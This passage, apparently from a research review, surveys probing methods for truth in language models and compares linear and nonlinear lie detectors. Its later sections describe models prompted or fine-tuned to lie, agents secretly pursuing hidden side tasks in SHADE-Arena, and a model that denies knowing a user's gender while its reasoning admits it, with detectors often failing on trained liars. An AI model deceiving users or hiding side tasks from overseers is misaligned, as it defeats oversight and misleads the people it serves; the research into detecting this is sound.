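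The ranking can also reveal that the pairs differ in more than truth. COPA is a set of questions about cause and effect, each with two answer choices, on which CCS averaged only 59%. Two directions stood out from the rest. The stronger one indicated which choice described something unpleasant, and the second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes. COPA's choices often differ in sentiment, though nobody had added this difference as a distraction.

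### Removing the distractions

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) try to remove salient but irrelevant properties before training the probe. They average the two halves of each pair, cluster the averages, and normalise the "Yes" and "No" halves separately within each cluster.

In the "Banana" experiment, the clusters should separate the two extra words. Within the "Banana" cluster the extra word never changes, so its product with s is the same as s up to sign, and normalisation removes both. The truth of the completed text still varies within the cluster and survives. On film reviews with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, the accuracies were:

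| Method | Random words added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| First principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| First principal component with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Laurito and colleagues found the distractions somewhat weaker overall than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. They also failed to reproduce a third experiment on three models. In the original experiment, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and almost half of the CCS probes predicted those answers.

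Cluster normalisation could also remove truth itself. Averaging the two halves cancels s and ys, but not the right answer y. If y is salient enough, the clusters will separate questions whose answer is "Yes" from those whose answer is "No". Within each cluster y is constant, so ys is the same as s up to sign, and normalisation removes it. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages contain no information about truth, and say this seems to hold in practice. For film reviews the average very likely does encode the sentiment, so the method probably worked because the distractions were more salient than the sentiment.

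Cluster normalisation also doesn't help when the wording of the prompt changes how salient truth is. On a set of true and false claims, CCS got 66% right with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful professor. Logistic regression got 81% in both cases, so the information was equally available. Cluster normalisation changed the CCS results by at most one point.

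### CCS in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use CCS, though more often as a baseline or a diagnostic tool than as a lie detector. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied it to models with up to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They paired harmful claims about social groups with harmless opposites, completed each claim with "Yes" and "No", and checked whether the probe accepted one claim of each pair and rejected the other. Some of the opposites differed from the harmful claim only by the word "not". Replacing "not" with a meaningless string, as a control, lowered the scores of models that had separated the claims well, so their probes had not merely detected an extra word.

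The test adds a constraint that CCS lacks, since most labellings would not give opposite labels to the two claims in every pair. But labelling the claims by harmfulness also satisfies this constraint, whether or not the model represents them as true or false. A good score therefore shows that the probe consistently separates harmful claims from harmless ones, and is weaker evidence about which claims the model represents as true.

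*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization, a newer method that does not use a probe. It searches for a set of labels that the model can predict well from one another, with a penalty for contradictions such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search begins with a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and usually keeps a change only if it improves the total score. Training the model on the resulting labels worked as well as training it on the correct ones for judging answers to mathematics problems and to questions about common misconceptions.

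The method uses the model's own predictions, so truth doesn't have to be a direction in any layer, but it still has to be salient. Wen and colleagues had a model choose the better of two poems, where "better" secretly meant containing the word "sun". As they expected, the method did no better than chance, because the model had no basis for connecting quality with the sun. Labels based on any concept the model has learned well are easy to predict from one another, just as any labelling of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss.

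Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, the principal component method and several prompting methods under harder conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One dataset contained public statements with two unrelated labels, factual correctness and political leaning. Most methods separated the statements by political leaning even when prompted about correctness. A probe trained on labelled number comparisons, an easier task, was also unreliable.

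They also trained on sequences of computer commands, of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe, and on a mixture of mathematics problems and political opinions. None of the methods worked reliably. CCS has difficulty when 99% of the commands are safe because normalisation removes most of the difference it relies on. It also has difficulty with political opinions, because its confidence loss pushes the probe towards a definite answer where there is none.

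Canavan and colleagues then tried two remedies. One combined several unsupervised predictors, in case truth was a salient feature but not the most salient one. The other added labelled examples of an easier task to the unsupervised training, to exclude features unrelated to truth. Each sometimes helped, but neither solved the problem reliably.

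## Is truth linearly decodable in language models?

For short factual statements, truth is linearly decodable in the middle layers of many language models. A linear probe trained on varied examples can classify about 94% of statements correctly, even on topics missing from its training data. Probes trained on narrower data often fail, notably on statements that contain "not". Nonlinear probes have mostly failed in the same cases, which suggests that the usual cause is the training data or the model itself rather than a nonlinear encoding.

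### A nonlinear probe that failed on "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued that a language model needs some notion of truth to predict text well. For example, the sentence after "The sun orbits the Earth" may well describe this as a misconception from the past, while the sentence after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be about other planets.

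To look for this notion, they compiled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They ran each statement through a model, trained an MLP probe on the activations from five topics, and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning which cities are in which countries. The probe had three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 neurons, or about 1.1 million weights.

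At the best layer, the probe's accuracy averaged 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. For LLaMA2-7b, it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Showing OPT a few labelled statements and asking it about a new one gave only 54%. The same kind of probe trained on activations from BERT, an older and smaller model, also got 54%. Shuffling the labels randomly lowered the probe's accuracy on its own training data from 86% to 63%, so it wasn't simply memorising the statements.

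Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested this kind of probe on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", and it failed to generalise to them. They concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. That feature might be whether the two things named are associated, as "Paris" and "France" are even when the sentence contains "not".

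The probe was nonlinear, so a linear decision boundary can't explain the failure. If every training statement is affirmative, "the statement is true" and "the city is in the country named" have the same label in every example. Those labels can't determine which of the two a classifier should detect, whether it is linear or nonlinear.

### Linear structure that transfers

Marks and Tegmark responded with simpler datasets, each limited to one template and topic, and included negated or opposite versions of the statements. They first plotted the activations of LLaMA-2 models along their top two principal components. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Finding principal components does not require labels, so truth must have been one of the most prominent differences between these otherwise uniform statements.

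The separation also carried over to new topics. In both of these models, linear probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Logistic regression, difference-of-means probes and CCS all reached this accuracy.

Such a probe might detect plausible text instead of truth, since true statements are often more probable. But negation reverses this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model ranks "France" as the most probable country, even though that makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and the text's probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely continuations of nonfactual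 text. On datasets where true statements tend to be less probable, these probes did worse than chance at detecting truth, so the models' activations must contain information about truth beyond plausibility.

Their causal evidence is weaker on this point. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data increased the effect of steering along the probe's direction. On the scale described earlier, where 1 means the model confidently treats false statements as true, the difference-of-means score in the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 0.77 to 0.85. However, they measured this effect only on the statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. The direction for likely text scored 0.70 there, almost as high as a truth direction.

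The plots also showed that the linear structure breaks down in some layers. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite for affirmative and negated statements. In somewhat later layers the two directions were roughly perpendicular, and later still they aligned.

### Two directions, one of them an XOR

A simple formula can account for both this rotation and the failure on "not". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) describe each statement by two numbers. Its truth τ is +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and its polarity p is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. They approximate the activations at the final full stop as

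h ≈ μ + τg + τpq,

where μ is the average for statements with the same topic and polarity. The vector g is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The vector q is a polarity-sensitive direction: it points towards the true statements among affirmative ones, but towards the false statements among negated ones. They fitted both vectors by least squares, using equal numbers of statements from each dataset.

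The last term contains the product of two yes-or-no features, which is their XOR up to sign:

| Statement | Truth, τ | Polarity, p | Product, τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok is in Thailand | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Bangkok is in Canada | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Bangkok is not in Thailand | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Bangkok is not in Canada | +1 | −1 | −1 |

As in Marks's XOR experiments, this product shows whether the core claim (that the city is in the country named) is true, with or without "not" in the sentence.

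A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements uses the direction g + q, since p is always +1 there, but negated statements separate along g − q. As in the earlier salience calculation, with polarity as the property that never varies in training, the probe's score on negated statements varies with truth as

τ(g + q)·(g − q) = τ(|g|² − |q|²).

If g and q have the same length, the score contains no information about the truth of negated statements. If q is longer, the probe systematically labels true negated statements as false. Both results hold even if g and q aren't perpendicular.

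The formula also fits the rotation in LLaMA-2. The directions g + q and g − q are opposite if g is zero, perpendicular if g and q are equally long, and identical if q is zero. The early layers therefore seem to mostly encode the core claim, and later layers seem to combine it with "not" to compute whether the sentence is true.

If so, truth is nonlinearly encoded in those early layers. A statement's truth is the product of its core claim's truth value and its polarity. If the activations contain both factors but not their product, no linear probe can exceed 75% accuracy on a balanced mix of affirmative and negated statements. A quadratic probe could compute the product, but the model also computes it a few layers later.

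Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions at layer 12 of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, on topics they had not used to fit the directions. The general direction, g, classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. The other direction, q, was accurate on affirmative statements but got almost all negated ones wrong, as expected of a direction that encodes the core claim.

They also built a complete classifier, which they call TTPD. It measures how far a statement's activations lie along g and along a direction for polarity, then fits logistic regression to these two numbers. It also multiplies the first number by the square root of the number of tokens, because they found that projections on g shrink as statements get longer. Without that correction, TTPD is an ordinary linear probe, as the formula in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes clear.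 With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in the training data, the average accuracies were:

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |

On new topics, plain logistic regression did as well as the method designed around the two directions. Including negated statements in the training data seems to matter more there than separating g from q explicitly.

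To test whether truth has more than two directions, they averaged the activations of the true statements and of the false statements in each dataset, then ran principal component analysis on the averages. With affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the variation. Adding negated statements gave two large components, one with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to g and the other with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to q. Adding statements with "and" and "or" did not produce a third. The same structure appeared in Gemma-7B and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

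A linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities after both directions were removed from the activations. This suggests that some other features correlate with truth only within a topic. A probe trained on one topic can rely on such features and then fail on another.

A nonlinear probe could in principle improve on these results, because g uses only part of the available signal. Bürger and colleagues note that also using q would increase accuracy if one could estimate the polarity reliably. A quadratic probe can use q by multiplying the projection on q by the projection on the polarity direction. Because p × τp = τ, the product is a second estimate of truth. If the two estimates were equally reliable and their errors were independent and normally distributed, averaging them would reduce an error rate of 6% to about 1.4%. The gain would be smaller if many of the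 errors come from facts the model doesn't know.

### Does the probe or the model fail on negation?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, repeated the negation test in eight models with three linear probes (logistic regression, difference of means and a linear support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin) and an MLP. They trained each probe on affirmative statements about one topic and tested it on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

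In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, all the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and on five in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, or six in the version trained to follow instructions. From the chat version of the 13-billion-parameter model onwards, the differences between probes were negligible. The MLP therefore did not succeed where the linear probes failed, and the results depended much more on the model than on the probe.

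The formula from the previous section suggests why. For a difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements, the AUROC on negated ones exceeds 0.5 when g is longer than q. If this explains the results, more capable models encode the truth of the whole sentence more strongly relative to that of the core claim. This matches what Marks and Tegmark saw for "larger than" and "smaller than", whose directions were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model and aligned in the 70-billion-parameter one. But an AUROC above 0.5 is only better than chance, and a probe that scored 0.6 would still be a poor detector.

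Despite the failure in the smallest models, their activations may still contain information about negated statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, whose study appears below, trained new probes on negated statements, and both linear and MLP probes separated true from false about as well as on the original statements. They conclude that the problem lies in the trained probe rather than in the model's representation. Their results are compatible with those of Bao and colleagues, because each kind of statement can be linearly separable along its own direction, g + q or g − q, even if the two directions aren't similar.

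### Why would truth become linear?

Language models are trained to predict text, not to judge whether it is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that tracking truth helps with this prediction because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat.

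As evidence, they used a collection of news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2% of the events were labelled as certainly not having happened, and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because a report that an attack did not happen is usually true, so the result might only show that negations cluster within articles.

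The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the news data. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of four tokens, namely a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. An example in words would be "the capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that checks the first pair can therefore predict the second attribute better. If there are many possible attributes, the average saving is

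H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits,

which is 1 bit if half of the sequences are true but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

A one-layer model trained on 512 subjects and 99% true sequences memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. It then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a false first pair. A linear probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was abrupt. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false pair. This order makes sense because a model can't check a statement against a fact it hasn't memorised, and the check reduces the average loss only slightly, so there is little pressure to learn it quickly.

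In a simplified version of the model, attention does the check by adding the subject's memorised attribute to the activations and subtracting the subject itself. It also adds the subject that the stated attribute belongs to and subtracts the stated attribute. These four terms largely cancel if the subject and stated attribute match. Otherwise, all four remain and the activation vector is longer.

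At this point the model encodes truth by magnitude. True statements lie near the centre and false ones lie further out, in a different direction for each wrong pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate the two at this stage. But transformers contain normalisation steps, which rescale the activation vector to a standard length, and in this model one such step makes truth linearly decodable.

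Suppose every vector has a component of 1 along a fixed direction c, and the remainder is perpendicular to c, with length 0 for true statements and 2 for false ones. Before normalisation, both classes have the same projection on c. Dividing each vector by its length leaves the projection at 1 for true statements and reduces it to 1/√(1 + 4), or about 0.45, for false ones. A threshold of 0.7 on the projection then separates the two classes. The same rescaling also helps the model by making its prediction of the next attribute more confident after a true pair than after a false one.

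In the trained one-layer networks, linear probes did no better than guessing before the normalisation step but succeeded after it. If a linear probe fails on raw activations, a researcher could therefore try normalising them first, which is a much simpler nonlinear step than an MLP.

Transformers with two to nine layers also went through the same two phases when trained on English sentences about one type of fact at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction to the activations tended to make the correct answer more probable again, so the model probably uses something like the truth of earlier statements.

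However, Ravfogel and colleagues doubt that large models use exactly this mechanism, and they did not test whether one direction emerges for many types of fact. The mechanism also doesn't account for negation, because comparing a stored attribute with a stated one gives the same result for "Bangkok is in Thailand" and "Bangkok is not in Thailand". By itself, it would therefore produce the direction for the core claim, and the model would need a further step to get the general truth direction.

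### When the wording changes

A probe can also fail because the text is unfamiliar to the model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering the words to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how far each version was from the model's training data using perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability.

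They trained and tested new probes on every altered version, whereas the usual question is whether an old probe transfers. Because the training data always contained the same kind of alteration as the test data, a fall in accuracy would mean that truth had become harder to read from the activations themselves.

On the original statements compiled by Azaria and Mitchell, linear and MLP probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 both had an AUROC of at least 0.96, but AUROC fell for both as perplexity increased. The table gives the slope of AUROC against perplexity for several models, on those statements and on MMLU, a set of exam questions paired with right or wrong answers. A more negative slope means a faster decline.

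| Model | Statements, linear | Statements, MLP | MMLU, linear | MMLU, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −1.89 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −3.35 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −1.39 | −1.66 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

The MLP probes did not close the gap here either. Across eight models and four datasets, their AUROC fell faster than the linear probes' AUROC in 19 cases, more slowly in 11 and at the same rate in two. Many of the differences were within the margins of error. This count leaves out two Gemma 3 models where almost all the linear probes' slopes were exactly zero, possibly because those probes hadn't learned anything.

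The similar declines of the linear probe and the MLP suggest that altered wording weakens or removes the signal. If it only made the boundary between true and false nonlinear, we would expect the MLP to perform better than the linear probe. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model had answered correctly, so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain it.

Less worrying explanations could account for part of the decline. A typo in a city's name can make a statement hard for anyone to judge, and machine translation can introduce errors. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. A model may need more layers to process garbled text, so truth might have been easier to decode at a later layer.

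Length may matter too. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, some of the steepest declines were on history questions with long passages, while the decline was much slower on sociology questions, which were about a tenth as long. This would fit Bürger and colleagues' finding that the truth signal is smaller in longer statements, since the same amount of noise obscures a weaker signal more.

### From statements to other tasks

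Results are mixed on whether truth probes transfer between tasks. Haller and colleagues cite several papers in which probes failed on new datasets or tasks, and others in which probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills or reasoning.

Bao and colleagues got more encouraging results with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They trained the same four kinds of probe on simple affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on statements with "and" and "or", exam and trivia questions, questions about a given passage, and summaries of news articles. The probes generally transferred to all of these, if an AUROC above 0.5 counts as transfer. On exam questions, they usually did better than probes trained on exam questions. The linear support vector machine did best on the exam and trivia questions, so the nonlinear probe had no advantage there.

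Bao and colleagues also used this linear probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. Before filtering, 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. It kept about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. The truth direction transferred to this task, but not well enough for the probe to check facts reliably.

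One nonlinear readout did transfer better than a linear one. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations with a summary of how a part of the network would respond to small changes in its input. This summary depends nonlinearly on the activations, so even a linear probe trained on it is a nonlinear probe of the activations. They trained difference-of-means probes on the summaries and on ordinary activations to tell likely from unlikely text. When tested on Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets, the probes trained on the summaries generalised better. Because the training labels concerned plausibility, this result doesn't show that the method would beat a linear probe trained on varied true and false statements.

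Most of this research uses facts that a model can recall. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, extracts a truth direction in 14 models from differences between closely matched true and false statements. The paper ends with a preregistered prediction about whether the same arrangement extends to statements whose truth a model has to compute. A probe for errors in arithmetic or code would depend on whether it does.

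### Curved encoding or narrow data?

Narrow training data explains most of the probes' failure on negated statements in capable models. Once the training data included negated statements, logistic regression was 94.5% accurate on new topics, so a nonlinear probe could have added at most 5.5 percentage points. More varied data would also help keep probes from relying on features that correlate with truth only within one topic.

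The decline on altered wording probably has a different cause. Haller and colleagues trained their probes on matching data and also tried a nonlinear probe, but neither prevented the decline. An MLP can miss a nonlinear code, as happened with the onion codes in recurrent networks. These results therefore don't rule out a curved encoding, but a weaker signal is the simpler explanation.

Nonlinear encoding is most likely in early layers and weaker models, where the activations may contain the core claim and the word "not" but not yet their product. One could test this by training linear and quadratic probes at every layer on a balanced mix of affirmative and negated statements. If the quadratic probe did well on new topics at a layer where the linear probe's accuracy stayed at or below 75%, truth would be nonlinearly encoded there. The usual negation test can't reveal this because it trains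 probes only on affirmative statements.

"And" and "or" don't require a product, so the accuracy of 70 to 75% on them need not be another sign of curvature. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the truth of the two parts, each +1 or −1, and let c be +1 for "or" and −1 for "and". The whole statement is true exactly when τ₁ + τ₂ + c is positive, which a linear probe can compute if the activations contain all three. Unlike "not", which reverses the effect of the core claim, "and" and "or" only move the threshold. A probe trained without "and" or "or" statements cannot learn how far to move it, and Bürger and colleagues found that different types of statement need different thresholds.

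## Do nonlinear probes detect lies better than linear ones?

Nonlinear probes usually detect lies slightly better than linear ones when the lies resemble their training data, but their advantage on unfamiliar lies is small and inconsistent. Better training data helps more than making the probe nonlinear, and so can giving the probe activations from several tokens and layers together.

### A lie is a mismatch

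Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, even if they happen to be true. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Answering "Sydney" would be an honest mistake and answering "Canberra" would be a knowing falsehood, but a detector that checked only the facts would flag the first and miss the second.

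The main theoretical argument for nonlinear lie detectors is that honesty is another case of XOR. Let k be +1 if the model holds a claim to be true and −1 if it holds it to be false. Let s be +1 if the model asserts the claim and −1 if it denies it. The model is honest when k and s are equal, so honesty is the product ks, which is XOR up to sign. If the activations contain k and s but not their product, no linear probe can detect lies reliably, but a quadratic probe can, by multiplying k and s.

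The argument is weaker for lies that the model is instructed to tell. Let r be +1 if the prompt instructs the model to be honest and −1 if it instructs the model to lie. A model that follows its instructions says s = kr, so ks = k²r = r. The label "lie" is then the same as the instruction, which a linear probe can probably detect. The probe could score well without comparing the model's statement with its belief, and then fail on a model that lies without being told to.

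### The linear starting point

Many recent lie detectors build on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. The team put system prompts that asked for honesty or deception before short factual statements and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. To score a new response, they averaged the probe's output over the response's tokens. Jayabahu points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) that the training labels record which instruction the model received, so they match actual lying only to the extent that the model obeys.

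The probe nevertheless transferred well to deceptive scenarios it had not been trained on, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 in a 70-billion-parameter model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe flagged at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones.

Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set that threshold incorrectly. It used the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the harmless responses, instead of each response's average score. After they corrected this, the detection rate on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

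### Quadratic probes on unfamiliar lies

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested whether more flexible probes transfer better. They trained several kinds of probe on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of deceptive conversations, and tested them on four sets of lies from an existing benchmark. In one set, a model follows an instruction to convince the user that it is, for example, human. In another, researchers had trained the model to treat the user as having a particular gender and deny knowing it. In the other two sets, which concern dangerous knowledge in biology and computer security, the model either picks an answer it knows to be wrong or denies knowing how to do something.

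The quadratic probe was Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial classifier, limited to degree two. The table shows AUROCs for probes about two-thirds of the way through each model. The Mistral Small 3.1 probes were trained on fabrications, and the Gemma 2 27B probes were trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations.

| Type of lie | Mistral, linear | Mistral, quadratic | Gemma, linear | Gemma, quadratic |
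|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Moustafa and colleagues also probed an earlier layer of Mistral. Across all 12 comparisons, the quadratic probe did better than the linear one in six and worse in six. Its largest gain was on Gemma's denials of dangerous knowledge, where the AUROC rose from 0.35 to 0.54, which is still close to guessing. They did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

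The linear probe's score of 0.13 is more informative than a score of 0.5, because reversing the probe would give 0.87. The activations therefore contain a linear signal that separates these lies from honest answers, but the probe ranks them in the wrong order. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents direct fabrications and denials of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned to detect confident claims, which fabrications typically make. These lies are denials, so such a probe would rank the honest answers as more deceptive.

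A second test shows how much the training data matters. After each response, the researchers added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", then trained a linear probe on the activations at the final token. The probe trained on their general data had an average AUROC of 0.41 in Mistral over the four test sets and two layers. The average rose to 0.93 when they trained a new linear probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. This second probe may partly rely on clues specific to each set, such as the topic of the question, so 0.93 is an optimistic estimate of how well a linear probe can detect lying. But the result shows that a straight boundary can separate most of these examples, and that the first probe's boundary was in the wrong place.

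Among linear probes trained on fabrications, exaggerations or omissions, none was the best on every test set, and training on a mixture of the three never gave the best result. With only 1,000 examples, a mixture contains few of each type, and a much larger dataset gave different results.

### Four probes trained on the same data

Hollinsworth and colleagues compiled FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and trained four kinds of probe on it. In many of the conversations, the assistant first answers a question truthfully or falsely. The user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no. All four combinations occur, so a probe can't succeed by detecting only one of the two answers.

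The linear and MLP probes both read one token near the end of the conversation. For each kind, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one probe on each of six layers and averaged the six results. The MLP had 256 hidden neurons per layer. Since both probes receive the same activations, comparing them shows the effect of a nonlinear boundary.

The other two probes also read many tokens and combine the six layers. The covariance probe compresses the activations at each token and measures how the resulting numbers vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers. The table gives AUROCs on held-out conversations from the same dataset. The linear and MLP scores are averages over the separate layers, which may understate how well the combined probes do.

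| Model | Linear | MLP | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.923 | 0.917 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The MLP beat the linear probe by 0.031 on Qwen and 0.013 on Nemotron. On Kimi K3 it did slightly worse, because Hollinsworth and colleagues had chosen the training settings on Qwen. With the best settings they found for Kimi K3, the MLP reached 0.946. So changing the settings affected the MLP's score about as much as replacing the linear probe with an MLP did on Qwen. The linear probe may also be able to score higher, since its loss was still falling at the highest learning rate they tried.

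The two probes that take many tokens as input did better than those that only add a nonlinear boundary. The number of weights can't explain this, because on Qwen the covariance probe has about 3.2 million weights, fewer than the 6.3 million in the six MLPs combined. But both many-token probes are also nonlinear, so without a linear probe that uses the same tokens and layers, we can't tell how much of their lead comes from the additional input.

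The gap between the probes narrowed on unfamiliar data from SHADE-Arena. In these tasks, an AI agent does ordinary work with software tools and, in half of the runs, also follows instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and used the probes to score the step. On the larger models except Kimi K3, the AUROCs of all four probes were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the linear probe scored 0.89, the MLP 0.94 and the other two 0.98.

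The ranking also changed with the model and the threshold. With each detector allowed to flag 1% of innocent steps, the linear probe caught the most hidden-task steps on Nemotron-3 Ultra, while the covariance probe did best on Qwen3.5-397B. On BashArena, a second set of agent tasks, the linear and MLP probes for Kimi K3 both scored between 0.73 and 0.85, depending on the question asked. The two probes that read many tokens scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so using an MLP on a single token was not enough to match them.

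More data helped every kind of probe. On the three largest models, performance on SHADE-Arena kept rising as Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the training set from 3,000 to 153,000 conversations. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 reached by the strongest language model that monitored the agents' actions by reading the text.

The inserted question may also help a linear probe by making the model do the nonlinear computation. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored each conversation twice, once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and used the difference between the two scores. Suppose the question is "Did you respond truthfully?" The reply "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a lie, so the truth of the reply is the product of the reply and the model's earlier honesty. As with the contrast pairs in CCS, a linear probe can use this product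 only if the model has computed it. More capable models may compute it more reliably. On SHADE-Arena, every probe did much worse on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones.

### Why detectors fail on models trained to lie

Most of these tests use models that were prompted to lie. A model that learned during training to conceal something, and does so without being told to lie in the conversation, is more dangerous. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested both cases.

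For prompted lies, they asked 31 open-weight models trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. The models had between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. The researchers then used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, and compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- The "Did you lie?" probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer. Its training examples include liars that confess and liars that deny it, so the answer alone doesn't reveal every lie.
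- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie and fits logistic regression to how strongly the model prefers "yes" or "no" for each.
- The fourth detector is another language model that reads the full conversation, including the model's written reasoning.

All four detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and the model's score on a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

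The trained lies come from 13 models with hidden behaviours, fine-tuned from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One of the 13 treats every user as female. When a user asks it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses feminine forms for the user. But when the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says no, even though it writes in its reasoning that it does know and should deny knowing.

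The table shows median scores for prompted lies by the two original models and for lies by their fine-tuned versions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it accepts, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
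| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

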